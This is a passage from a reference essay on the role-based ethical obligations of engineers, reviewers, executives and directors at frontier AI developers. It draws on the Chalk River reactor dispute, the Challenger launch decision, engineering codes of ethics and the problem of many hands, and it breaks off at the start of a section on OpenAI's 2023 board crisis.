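# Role-based obligations of engineers and executives at frontier AI developers

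## What a role can change about what someone ought to do

Role morality is the part of ethics about the duties and permissions people have because of a position they hold. For example, a judge must stay out of a case that involves a friend, and a defence lawyer may keep a murderer's secret. Philosophers developed it mainly for law, medicine, government and business, but it applies equally to frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Their staff build and sell systems that could do a great deal of harm, and a common defence of a disputed decision is that somebody was doing their job.

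Five kinds of job matter most. Engineers write the code, run the training and tend to see faults first, so they control the quality of the work and what they report about it to management. Safety reviewers test a model for dangerous abilities and write up the results, some of which the company publishes in a system card, the safety report released with a model. They usually make recommendations but not the final decision. The chief executive sets budgets and pace, and ultimately decides whether to release a model. Directors can appoint and dismiss the chief executive. They owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to use power over another's interests loyally and with care, but they depend heavily on what management tells them. Policy officers deal with legislators, regulators and the press, so they control much of what outsiders learn. Titles and powers differ between companies, and one person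 can hold two positions, such as chief executive and director.

Each position brings duties, called role obligations. A safety reviewer, unlike an accountant at the same company, has to look for dangerous behaviour in a model and report what they find. An engineer may also have an obligation from outside the company, since engineering codes of ethics put public safety first.

A role can add obligations to ordinary morality, the duties people have whatever their job, such as not harming, not deceiving and helping in an emergency. A role-relative permission is a claimed exemption from some of those duties because of one's position. For example, an employee who learns of a serious danger and tells nobody may cite a confidentiality agreement, though a passer-by who did the same would be doing wrong. Such permissions need more defending than added obligations because they release people from ordinary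 duties. One rule can create both an obligation and a permission, as when a lawyer's duty to keep a client's secret also permits her to withhold it from people with strong reasons to want it.

### Three models

Hamish Russell's *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering* (2025) sorts possible accounts of how a role can change what someone ought to do into three models. Each model is a rule about which reasons the holder of a role may act on, where a reason is a consideration that counts for or against doing something. Below, P stands for the reasons that bear on someone simply as a person, and R for the reasons that the role adds (these labels are not Russell's).

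- Balancing: act on P and R together. The holder puts the role's reasons on the scales with everybody's reasons and does whatever the total most strongly supports.
- Shielding: if the role is legitimate, act on R alone. If it is not, go back to balancing.
- Filtering: if the role is legitimate, its rules mark out a set E of ordinary reasons to leave aside. Act on R together with whatever in P lies outside E.

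Russell points out that the filtering rule becomes the balancing rule when E is empty. When E includes all of P, it becomes the shielding rule. Most of the practical argument is therefore about what E should include.

On the balancing model, the rules of a job are rules of thumb. David Luban, a legal ethicist whom Russell takes as the model's clearest defender, would have a lawyer ask whether the good done by breaking a rule in a particular case would outweigh the damage to the institution's mission. Critics reply that the role then no longer affects the decision, since the lawyer reasons as anyone would.

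The shielding model appeals more to practitioners. Russell takes an example from Michael Quinlan, a senior British civil servant. Asked whether the prime minister is doing a good job, a cabinet minister must say yes, an opposition spokesman must say no, and a civil servant must decline to answer. Quinlan thought it silly to judge any of them without regard to their position. But he also held that no position excuses anyone from being honest or avoiding gratuitous hurt. On a strict shielding view, it is hard to see why those two requirements still apply when the rest do not.

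Russell prefers filtering, and takes his account of how it works from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz imagines a soldier, Jeremy, whose officer orders him to seize a tradesman's van. A friend gives Jeremy good reasons to refuse. Jeremy thinks that weighing those reasons is not his business, so he can obey without believing that the order outweighs them. Raz calls such an order an exclusionary reason, meaning a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Its scope is limited. An order cannot exclude the reasons against torture, so if the officer told Jeremy to torture the tradesman, Jeremy should refuse.

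On this view, an institution's justification and its legitimacy affect its officers' reasons in different ways. Justification, meaning how much good the institution does and how fairly, comes in degrees and determines how much weight the role's own reasons have. Legitimacy, by contrast, is a threshold. An institution that meets it can give its officers reasons to exclude other reasons, even if it is unfair or badly designed in places. Russell sets the threshold low and acknowledges that he does not argue against philosophers who set it high, some so high that perhaps no existing institution meets it. The choice of threshold matters because someone who doubts that a private company has any standing to impose large risks on the public will not accept that it can give its staff reasons to exclude other reasons.

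### The Chalk River reactor

Russell's clearest case for filtering comes from nuclear regulation. The National Research Universal reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, produced isotopes that hospitals around the world used in scans and cancer treatment. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, ran it under a licence from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, whose president was Linda Keen. In November 2007 AECL shut the reactor down for routine maintenance. The licence required two of the cooling pumps to have an emergency power supply that could survive an earthquake. During the shutdown, it emerged that AECL had not connected the pumps to one. Keen later testified that the company had told the commission at least three times that this upgrade was in place.

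The reactor stayed shut and isotopes ran short. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Natural Resources' *Evidence* (2008), about 30,000 patients a week had nuclear scans in Canada, and the health minister, Tony Clement, said Canadian supply had fallen by 65 per cent. His medical advisers thought roughly a tenth of the affected patients faced life-and-death decisions.

The Federal Court's *Reasons for Judgment and Judgment* (2009), from a lawsuit Keen later brought, gives the sequence of events. On 27 November AECL proposed to restart with one pump connected. The commission replied that this would require a licence change, a hearing, and an adequate safety case (a documented argument that the plant would be safe in that condition). AECL dropped the idea on 2 December and revived it on 7 December. The next day, a Saturday, the minister of natural resources, Gary Lunn, asked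 Keen on a conference call to convene a hearing at once to approve a restart. She replied that she was waiting for AECL's application and could deal with it quickly when it came. AECL said it could send the papers by 13 December.

On 10 December the government issued the *Directive to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission Regarding the Health of Canadians* (2007), which required the commission to consider patients who depend on isotopes made in reactors. Keen received it at eleven the next morning. That afternoon ministers introduced a bill to let AECL run the reactor for 120 days despite the licence conditions on the pumps.

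Keen and Barclay Howden, one of her senior officials, appeared before the House of Commons (2007) that evening. Howden said that connecting one pump should make a damaging accident about 100 times less likely, and connecting both about 1,000 times. Keen said that a decision would take about a week once AECL sent a complete safety case, which it still had not done. She warned that under the bill AECL would be regulating itself. The House passed the bill unanimously, it became law on 12 December, and the reactor restarted on 16 December. In January 2008 the government removed Keen as president. Chase (2009), in *Ottawa's ouster of nuclear watchdog lawful, court rules*, reported that the court upheld the removal because she held the presidency at the government's pleasure.

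Two details in Russell's account need correcting. He writes that the regulator kept the reactor closed, but Keen testified that AECL itself extended the shutdown. A government member did, however, read back her own statement that the commission would have ordered the extension if AECL had not made it. Russell also gives her estimate as a one-in-a-thousand risk of major reactor failure. She told the committee that the chance of fuel failure with neither pump connected was one in a thousand, against what she called an international standard of one in a million.

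AECL (2008) disputed even that figure the same day. It said that no such standard existed and that one in a thousand was the assumed yearly chance of a severe earthquake. For an accident to follow, the grid, the diesel generators and the batteries would all have to fail, and the operators would have to do nothing. AECL had an obvious interest, but John Waddington, a retired director-general of the commission, had less of one and also thought she was seriously wrong. In *Never a real nuclear danger* (2008), he cited an analysis in which every defence fails and the most exposed member of the public receives 2.4 millisieverts of radiation. The commission's limit was 5, and researchers had seen no health effects below about 100.

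If the critics are right, the case for restarting was stronger than Russell supposes, and he already assumes that Parliament weighed things correctly. Their criticism does less to undermine his view of Keen. Her office existed to weigh the nuclear risk but, by her account, could not consider the isotope shortage at all. She could have misjudged the size of the risk and still been right that the shortage was not something her office could weigh.

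On the balancing model, Keen should have weighed the reactor's risk against the patients' need and, assuming Parliament got the balance right, let the reactor run. That is close to Lunn's complaint that she had shown a lack of leadership. A defender of balancing could try to defend her decision by adding another consideration, that a regulator who gives way to a minister's Saturday telephone call makes every later regulator easier to push. Russell doubts that any such defence can work without giving up the model's central idea, and objects that even then Keen would be thinking about the wrong question. The defence supports her decision better than he allows. But it makes her firmness depend on a forecast about future regulators, which a determined minister could dispute every time. Much of the reason for making regulators independent is to spare them that dispute.

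The shielding model justifies too much. It implies that Keen was right solely because she followed the rules of her office. By the same reasoning, anyone in a legitimate job who followed its rules would be right too.

Under filtering, isotope supply belonged in E for the regulator but not for Parliament, so Keen was right to refuse and Parliament was right to overrule her. Keen agreed, saying "Parliament is supreme, period," but she objected to the private pressure. Claude DeBellefeuille, whose party supported the bill, told Keen that the party had picked the lesser of two evils and had never doubted her judgment. Russell says Keen showed professional integrity, which means standing by a role's obligations under pressure to do something the role forbids, even if it would be right for someone without that role.

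But the contents of E were in dispute. Bradley Trost, a government member, pointed out to Keen that the commission's founding act required it to prevent unreasonable risk to people's health and safety, did not exclude cancer patients, and gave it emergency powers. Keen answered that isotope supply had never been part of the mandate, and that the government would not have needed its directive if the duty had already existed. On balance, the wording favours her, because it concerns risks "associated with" producing and using nuclear substances, and a shortage is a risk of not producing them.

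From 10 December, when the directive took effect, that argument supports the opposite conclusion, because the commission then had a legal duty to count the patients. Russell does not discuss this change, and it made little practical difference because Parliament acted so fast. But it means that the filter on Keen's office was not fixed, since the government changed it by a lawful, public process.

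### Secrets and discretion

Parliament could take the isotopes into account because it knew about them. The lawyers in the Buried Bodies Case, which is often taught in legal ethics courses, could not rely on others knowing what they knew. In 1973 Robert Garrow, whom police in New York State had arrested for murder, told his lawyers, Frank Armani and Francis Belge, that he had also killed two missing teenagers and where he had hidden the bodies. The lawyers went there and confirmed it. They kept the secret for months, even when the victims' parents came to them for news, though they did try to trade the information for a lighter sentence.

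Luban defends the lawyers on the balancing model, arguing that criminal defence's need for secrecy outweighs the parents' suffering. His critics object, with some force, that an anonymous tip to the police would have ended the families' uncertainty and done the institution almost no damage. On the filtering model, the question is whether a lawyer's duty of confidence covered a secret like this one, and the professional code of the time was unclear. Russell is inclined to think that the duty did cover it, and that the lawyers were right to feel terrible about keeping it. He reads the current American rules as making an exception where disclosure would prevent death or serious injury, but this would not have applied because Garrow's victims were already dead.

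Keen and the lawyers both believed that they had no choice, but many people who invoke their jobs do have one. Russell's example is Nick Naylor, the fictional tobacco lobbyist in the film *Thank You for Smoking*. When Naylor goes on television, his position lets him disregard the harm that cigarettes do, but it does not oblige him to use every trick he knows. E therefore has two parts: reasons that the holder of a role must leave aside and reasons that she may leave aside. Someone who relies on the optional part can still be criticized for how she uses it, just as a person with a right to free speech can be criticized for saying something vile.

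Russell suspects that most permissions in business are of the optional kind, including those that Joseph Heath derives from the benefits of market competition. A manager who pays as little as she can may be within her rights and still be greedy. Managers' duty to shareholders turns some of these options into obligations, but usually leaves managers wide discretion over how to meet it. Saying that an executive's position required a particular decision is therefore a much stronger claim, and harder to prove, than saying that the position allowed it.

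### Applbaum's objection

In *Ethics for Adversaries* (2000), the Harvard political philosopher Arthur Applbaum argues that institutions and their roles ordinarily cannot make it morally permissible to do what would otherwise be wrong. He directs this argument at lawyers, executives, officials and campaigners who act for one party by acting against another.

He asks the reader to imagine two countries. In Badland, everyone cheats, pollutes and dodges debts for personal gain. In Roland, everyone does the same things to the same people, but always as a faithful trustee for a client. The Rolanders take pride in their virtue. Their victims are no better off than Badland's, and a promise to wrong someone has no moral force, so it is hard to say what could make these acts permissible in Roland.

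Applbaum lists the usual answers in pairs, each with a modest claim and a stronger one, using the example of a political strategist who smears an opponent. The modest claim in each pair may well be true, but it justifies little. The stronger claim would justify a lot, but it is false and does not follow from the modest one.

| What may be true | What the strategist would need |
|---|---|
| Opponents expect slander and voters expect deception | They consent to it |
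| The rules of politics allow it | Fairness among the players makes it morally permissible |
| It does more good than harm overall | Nobody ends up worse off, and somebody gains |
| If I don't do it, someone else will | If I don't do it, someone else will do it more viciously |
| The rules of the job require it | Morality requires obeying the rules of the job |
| A professional should set aside her own interests | A professional should set aside her own moral judgment |

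He also denies that a practice can change what its members are doing by renaming it. A lawyer who deliberately causes a false belief is lying, even if he calls it zealous advocacy. He argues that anyone who claims that partisans on all sides add up to a good system has to show how, for example by explaining how misleading advertising produces an efficient market. Even where the mechanism works, it may be right for a society to allow an act that it would be wrong for a person to do. He finds an appeal to fair play most promising, on the principle that people who willingly benefit from a shared scheme have to accept its burdens. He thinks this could permit some sharp practice, under conditions he spells out.

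The underlying principle is that anyone who harms another person in the course of a job owes that person a reason she would accept if she were reasonable. An overall benefit to society is not enough, because the person harmed can ask why she should be harmed to produce it.

Applbaum's hardest case is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris. Louis XVI appointed Sanson, who later executed the king and then the members of one revolutionary faction after another as each lost power. Applbaum's *Professional Detachment* (2010), a reprint of a 1995 article, examines Sanson's defence. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 26 Applbaum, "Professional Detachment"* sets out that defence step by step as a debate with a critic, Mercier.

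Sanson first says he is a professional like a doctor or a soldier, with standards that his colleagues are best placed to judge. Mercier wants a reason that would move someone who is not an executioner. Sanson appeals to the rule of law. Courts pass sentence and he carries it out, and if he acted on his own opinion of each sentence, the result would be arbitrary. Mercier answers that the law may require executions but doesn't require anyone to become an executioner, and that Sanson kills for any master. Sanson replies that he serves public order and that without him there would be mobs. He says he would kill even the innocent if an authorised court had condemned them, because if he turned down the cases he disagreed with, every execution he did perform would become his own verdict on the victim, and he would be no better than a hired assassin.

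This last argument is good, and uncomfortably close to Keen's. In both, an official who starts choosing case by case has stopped doing the job. Applbaum argues that politicians, lawyers and executives defend themselves in much the same words as Sanson, and that anyone who finds that defense inadequate from an executioner ought to be uneasy about hearing it from the others.

The best reply for defenders of role morality is Russell's answer to the charge that filtering means switching off one's conscience. It takes moral judgment both to work out which reasons a role excludes and to notice when a case falls outside the exclusion. People also commit to a role as persons, and can be held to that commitment as persons. Keen gives defenders at least one example of an official whom most people would want to reason in this restricted way.

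The reply succeeds for Keen on grounds that Applbaum could probably accept. She deceived and coerced nobody. She openly withheld approval, and a body with authority over her reversed the result within days. Applbaum's thesis is about violating people, and the word "ordinarily" allows exceptions. The reply is much weaker for Sanson, because nobody he executed in error could appeal afterwards. Russell and Applbaum are therefore closer than their slogans suggest. Russell shows that a role can exclude reasons but admits that he can say little about what it takes to defend a particular exclusion. Applbaum's demand for a reason that the victim could accept partly fills that gap.

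### Four questions

The four questions below are this reference's synthesis of the debate, and neither philosopher proposes them. They apply to any claim that a position permits someone to ignore a consideration that would normally count, and they don't produce a score. A permission that passes all four is defensible. If it fails one, its holder needs a further reason, specific to the role, to keep ignoring the consideration. If it fails most, the holder has to weigh everything, as in the balancing model.

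1. Is the institution legitimate, and does ignoring this reason serve its purpose? Legitimacy comes cheaply on Russell's account, so the second half does most of the work. Keeping isotopes out of Keen's decision served independent safety regulation, and a lawyer's silence serves a fair trial. A lawful AI company passes the first half easily. Its policy officer would still struggle to show that leaving a known danger out of a briefing for legislators serves any purpose for which society lets companies exist.

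2. Does someone else have the information and authority to weigh the ignored reason? Parliament had both at Chalk River, and Russell says that he might judge Keen differently if lawmakers had been unable to react in time. Nobody outside the defence knew where Garrow's victims lay, which is a large part of why that case is so much harder. An engineer who leaves the release decision to the chief executive should know that the test results have reached the chief executive's desk. A chief executive who leaves public danger to the regulators needs a regulator who has heard of the danger and can do something about it.

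3. Could those who bear the risk reasonably accept the arrangement? The people who count here include those who never bought the product or signed anything, and it is not enough that they expect to be put at risk. A patient who missed a scan in December 2007 could accept a rule that confines safety regulators to safety, provided that Parliament can step in. The parents in the Buried Bodies Case are more difficult. One of them said years later that it was horrifying to hear that law schools teach the lawyers' conduct as correct. Whether a reasonable parent would accept the rule, knowing that any family may one day need a lawyer to confide in, remains open.

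4. At what point does the permission lapse? Jeremy's deference stops at torture. The lawyer's duty of silence gives way, under the current rules, when speaking would save a life. Keen's ground for ignoring the patients ended with the directive of 10 December. A permission with no such point is a shield, whatever its holder calls it. It also matters who applies the limit. Applbaum's Sanson names one, saying that he would resign if the state became so unstable that carrying out its sentences no longer kept order. The historical Sanson worked on through the Terror.

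## The Challenger launch and the engineer's duty to the public

Linda Keen kept to her role under pressure. On the night of 27 January 1986, Robert Lund, vice-president for engineering at the rocket maker Morton Thiokol, came under similar pressure and switched from his role as an engineer to his role as a manager. The space shuttle Challenger launched the next morning, and all seven people aboard died. The case is now standard in engineering ethics because it raises the question of whether an engineer who is also a manager may stop thinking as an engineer.

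### The night of 27 January 1986

Most of this account comes from testimony in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986). Thiokol built the shuttle's solid rocket boosters in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings at each joint kept the burning gas in. From December 1982, NASA classified the seal as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In 1985, after a flight damaged a seal, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, put a constraint on further launches and then waived it six times in a row. The officials who gave final approval for launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

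The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight, in January 1985, had been at 53°F (12°C). After that flight, Thiokol's engineers found jet-black grease between the two rings of some joints, which meant that hot gas had got past the first ring. Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, thought the cold had hardened the rubber, and he compared sealing a joint with it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The second ring could be relied on to back up the first for about 170 milliseconds after ignition, but then became much less reliable. Boisjoly feared that the cold would delay the first ring's sealing beyond that point.

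His evidence had gaps. Another flight had shown soot past the first ring at 75°F, though he said there was much less of it. When NASA staff asked him to quantify his concern, he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get data on how rubber springs back when it is cold.

On a conference call that began at 8:45 p.m., Lund recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against that advice. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him, but he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and by his own account may have said the rule could delay the launch until April. Thiokol then asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted thirty minutes.

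During the break Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again, with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior vice-president, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager then decided without the engineers. They reasoned that an O-ring could lose three times as much material as in the worst case so far and still seal, and that the second ring would hold if the first did not.

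At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the Kennedy Space Center, kept arguing with the two NASA managers in person. He told them he would not want to have to explain the decision to a board of inquiry.

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off. It was carrying Francis Scobee, Michael Smith, Ellison Onizuka, Judith Resnik, Ronald McNair, Gregory Jarvis and Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer". The launch director, Gene Thomas, had never heard of the 53-degree recommendation and testified that he would not have launched if he had.

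Lund explained that Thiokol was used to having to show Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, "we got ourselves in the thought process" of trying to prove that the boosters would not work, and could not do it. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that nobody could have proved it. If the engineers had concluded that every seal would fail, they would have been wrong, because five of the seals held during the launch.

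### Why an engineer needs a code

The philosopher Michael Davis gave the best-known reading of the case in "Thinking Like an Engineer" (1991). Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992) make the same argument at greater length in *Engineering Codes of Ethics*. They ask why Lund should have followed his profession's code when his employer's future, and perhaps his own job, seemed to depend on ignoring it.

They reject the easy answers that Lund had promised to follow a code or was legally bound by one. He may never have made such a promise, since he need not have joined a society that had a code, and no law bound all engineers to one. Their own answer starts from what engineering would be like without a code. Employers would sometimes ask an engineer to do something profitable that endangered other people. She could object only on grounds of personal conscience, and the employer could replace her with someone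 who had no such scruples. She would lose her job and the dangerous work would still go ahead. Knowing this, most engineers would keep quiet, including many who would much rather that no engineer did such work.

A code solves this problem if engineers generally follow it. An engineer who refuses can then say that the job itself rules out what the employer wants and that the next engineer would refuse too, so replacing her would gain the employer nothing. Luegenbiehl and Davis call the code a contract between professionals, though not a literal one. It gives each engineer reason to expect that others will back her up. In the filtering model's terms, the code excludes the employer's commercial interest from an engineer's judgment about safety. Lund could not justify an exception for himself by appealing to Thiokol's interests, because the code exists to protect engineers from that appeal.

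This is a good explanation of why an engineer who refuses needs the support of others, but it fits Lund's case less well. For most of their argument, Luegenbiehl and Davis assume, as they acknowledge, that he weighed Thiokol's interests against the crew's safety. By his own testimony, he went wrong earlier, when he let the burden of proof shift to those who objected to the launch. An engineer could put public safety above every commercial interest and still approve the launch if she thought that safety objections needed proof. So the duty has to include a rule that, when safety is in doubt, whoever wants to launch must show that launching is safe.

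Mason's instruction implied that a manager may disregard what an engineer must consider. That claim fails on all four of the questions set out earlier. Thiokol was a legitimate company, but setting aside its engineers' doubts did not serve the purpose of asking a contractor whether its rocket was safe. Nobody else was going to weigh those doubts properly, because NASA was relying on Thiokol's recommendation. The crew could not have accepted a danger that nobody had described to them. Nobody named a temperature below which managers could no longer set the doubts aside. Ordinary morality leads to the same conclusion, since it forbids exposing people to a serious and poorly understood risk of death without telling them.

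Boisjoly told the commission that managers have a right to hear an engineer and then decide, and that he had done all he could. Deferring to managers in this way is usually reasonable, but only if the people deciding have heard the objection. William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard at about 7 p.m. that some people at Thiokol were worried about the seals in the cold, and at 5 a.m. that the two sides had resolved the matter. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers were against the launch. Boisjoly could hardly have known how little would reach senior managers, so it is hard to blame him much. But Robert Ebeling, the engineer who had called the first meeting that afternoon, said ten years later that he should have done more, according to the Online Ethics Center.

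### What the codes require

In 1912, the American Institute of Electrical Engineers adopted one of the earliest American engineering codes, which told members that their first obligation was to protect a client's or employer's interests and that their main duty to the public was to educate it. Modern codes put the public first. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which many computer engineers join, uses the same phrase. The 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society for computing, makes the public good the primary consideration. The textbook chapter *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* interprets the NSPE requirement as applying to how engineers reason as well as what they do, much as a doctor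 choosing a treatment should think about the patient's health and not the hospital's income.

The three codes differ more on reporting danger. Under the NSPE code, an engineer whose judgment is overruled in a way that endangers people must tell "the appropriate authority", which, as Luegenbiehl and Davis point out, may be someone other than the employer or client. The IEEE code requires prompt disclosure of anything that might endanger the public. Under the ACM code, members should report risks, and if leaders do not act, it may be necessary to "blow the whistle", though the code warns that careless reporting can itself do harm. The NSPE rule is the most useful for someone in Boisjoly's position because it applies when a manager overrules an engineer. However, it does not specify who the appropriate authority is, and none of these codes can stop an employer from dismissing a member who follows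 it.

The ACM code has the most demanding rules on evaluating systems, the duty closest to a safety reviewer's work. *ACM's Code of Ethics Offers Updated Guidelines for Computing Professionals* quotes its requirements for "objective, credible evaluations" for employers, users and the public, and for "extraordinary care" in finding and reducing the risks of machine learning systems. Members must also disclose a system's limitations and potential problems to the appropriate parties. A reviewer who found a dangerous ability in a model and understated it in a system card would break the rules on objective evaluation and disclosure.

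This language leaves room for argument about who the public are. The astronauts worked for Thiokol's customer, so a legalistic reader could say that they were not members of the public. Luegenbiehl and Davis show that the obvious definitions fail. Defining "the public" as everyone equally would exclude a danger that strikes only children, and if the term means anyone at all, engineers could never build an aeroplane, because any aeroplane could endanger someone. In his 1991 article, Davis defined the public as people who are vulnerable to an engineer's work because they lack the information, knowledge or time to judge the danger for themselves. By that test, the crew were members of the public with respect to the O-rings, and so is nearly everyone who uses an AI model or lives with its effects.

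### Whether AI engineers have a profession

Davis's argument works only for people in a profession whose members follow a code. *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* says the usual marks of a profession are advanced expertise, self-regulation and service to a public good. Engineers at frontier AI developers clearly have the expertise. Many would say they serve a public good, and some joined for that reason, but they have almost no self-regulation.

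Nobody needs a particular degree, examination or licence to train an AI model, and employers decide who enters the field. ACM can expel a member who breaks its code, but membership is voluntary and expelled members can keep working. In *Ethics and engineering*, Davis holds that people commit themselves to the engineers' code when they claim to be engineers, even if they never promised anything. But several AI companies call their technical employees "members of technical staff" and others call theirs research scientists, so it is unclear how many of them have claimed to be engineers.

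Traditional engineering differs less from AI development than it seems to. American states license professional engineers, who usually need an approved degree, two examinations and several years of supervised work. A licensed engineer has to seal the plans for a public bridge, and a state board can revoke the licence. But most states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products, and Luegenbiehl and Davis observe that most engineers have no licence. They add that engineering societies rarely enforce their codes of ethics, so an engineer who breaks one mostly risks colleagues' disapproval.

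The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which sets the licensing exams that US states use, introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and gave it for the last time in April 2019. Fewer than a hundred people had taken it when the council announced it would end. Hardly anyone needed the licence because the exemption covered most software jobs.

Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, has argued that AI developers need a code of responsible conduct. He compares them with biomedical researchers, whose field is older and has much stronger professional norms. When He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, for example, scientists around the world condemned him and his university dismissed him. A Chinese court also sent him to prison, so professional disapproval was not the only penalty. Such disapproval would have even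 less force in frontier AI, where a researcher can have a brilliant career inside a company without needing a journal or a public grant.

Licensing would make the duty enforceable, but the case against it is fairly strong. The ACM opposed licensing software engineers in 1999, calling it premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. The objection that licensing is premature applies even more to frontier AI. A bridge engineer's examination tests methods that have worked for decades, whereas nobody yet has a settled method for showing that a frontier model is safe, and an examination written this year might be out of date by the next. Licences could also keep out capable people and favour companies that can afford the paperwork. Thiokol did not lack credentials either, since Lund and Mason were both engineers.

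A narrower scheme would avoid much of this. Governments could leave most AI engineers unlicensed and require a licensed reviewer to sign the safety evidence for a frontier model, as they do for bridge plans. The reviewer could then tell an impatient chief executive that she would lose her licence if she signed, and that any replacement would face the same risk. Davis's argument requires little more than this. The scheme's weak point is the standard for her review, which the field would first have to write.

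### Whether codes change what people do

A code of ethics can protect engineers who refuse only if it affects how they behave. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers who had at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined starting as lead developer at a company. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on ACM's code, and showed them a short version with a link to the rest. They told the others only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas, on matters such as collecting user data and reporting problems, and for each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

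Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any dilemma. Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, still called it admirable to keep such a code up to date (NC State, 2018).

The study makes a large effect unlikely but could easily have missed a modest one. On the dilemma about reporting, 71 per cent of the professionals who saw the code chose one particular action, against 59 per cent of those who did not. With groups of 49 and 56 people, chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps of roughly 18 percentage points or more. The comparison group had also heard that their company cared about ethics, so the researchers measured the effect of the code's text on top of a general reminder. Their study adapted an earlier one by Cleek and Leonard, who had found no effect among business students. Several other experiments outside computing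 did find fewer unethical choices when people had a code in front of them.

One dilemma was based on Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that cut a diesel car's emissions only when it detected an official test. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal would have written such software, while the other students were significantly more willing to do so. The published counts imply that 12 of the 63 students and 42 of the 105 professionals would have written it, although 100 of the professionals had said that ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important to success in an organisation. McNamara and colleagues suggest that familiar examples may influence developers more than principles do. That is plausible, but students who follow such news may be more careful anyway.

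None of this refutes Davis, because he never said that reading a code makes people behave better. He claims that a code works when engineers can count on one another to follow it, which a questionnaire filled in alone can't test. But he also accepts that a code would have no force if engineers generally ignored it, and the survey weakens his case on that point. Only 39 of the 105 professionals knew that ACM had a code of ethics, and an engineer can't expect colleagues to back her up under a code that most of them have never heard of.

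Interviews with AI developers suggest the same problem. *The Ethical Wisdom of AI Developers* (Griffin, Green and Welie, 2024) reports on interviews Tricia Griffin held with 40 developers from several continents between February and October 2022. Twenty-seven said that at some point in the previous five years they had not known the ethical thing to do with a dataset or a model. Griffin asked where they had gone for help, or would go if the situation arose. Fifteen named trusted colleagues, 11 named their managers, and nine said there was nowhere to go. None mentioned a code of ethics. The interviews took place before ChatGPT appeared, and the developers worked in fields from farming to finance, so staff at today's frontier companies may answer differently.

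### The problem of many hands

Even an engineer who knows the code of ethics may think it doesn't apply to her small part of the work. When many people contribute to a harm, it becomes hard to say who is responsible, and each of them has an excuse. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about government officials. Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computing, where teams build systems from parts that other teams wrote.

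Everyone involved in the Challenger launch decision could point to somebody else as responsible, and several of them were sincere. The engineers had given their advice and left the decision to managers. Thiokol's managers were answering a customer who plainly wanted to launch. Hardy had said he would defer to the contractor, and Lucas had seen a signed document recommending launch.

AI development divides the work even more finely. Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, interviewed 27 AI engineers, who often did not see the questions in responsible-AI guidelines as theirs to answer. Their systems combined modules that many people handled before anyone had a finished product. An engineer who speeds up training at a frontier developer may never see the tests for dangerous abilities, and the people who run those tests may have no say over whether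 the model is released.

Griffin, Green and Welie (2025), in *Excuses, excuses*, argue that this state of affairs is morally unjustifiable. Their article is a philosophical argument that draws on existing interview studies, so it can't show how common any particular excuse is. They use Applbaum's work on adversary roles and Alasdair MacIntyre's account of moral agency to ask what a good AI developer would be, then compare what developers say about themselves with the excuses that Thompson and Nissenbaum discuss. They write that developers are central to the business of AI, but that companies and the public treat them as marginal in moral decisions. The interviews also contain evidence against the excuses, because developers do think of themselves as responsible for more than their job description. But they lack a community that could examine their choices, and many of their workplaces make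 it hard to act on their own judgment.

The excuse from many hands wrongly assumes that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people share it. If two people ignore a fire alarm, neither is less to blame because the other ignored it too. An engineer who has little influence over a release can be blamed for less, but she still has a duty to report her findings accurately, because that part of the work was hers alone. McDonald couldn't stop the launch, but he made sure that the NASA managers in the room knew what he thought.

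Engineers have at least one institution of the kind that Griffin and colleagues say developers need. The NSPE's Board of Ethical Review answers members' questions and publishes its opinions. The society had collected about 200 of these in book form by the time Luegenbiehl and Davis wrote. A similar board for AI developers would need no licences or new laws. An engineer who had doubts about a release could check her reasoning with the board, and over time she could learn from its published opinions what to expect her colleagues to refuse.

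## The removal of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 and the duties of directors

Company directors, most of whom work part-time, always risk missing important information, as NASA's senior managers did when they never heard how many of Thiokol's engineers opposed the Challenger launch. On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within five days, Altman had his job back and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

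### Five days in November

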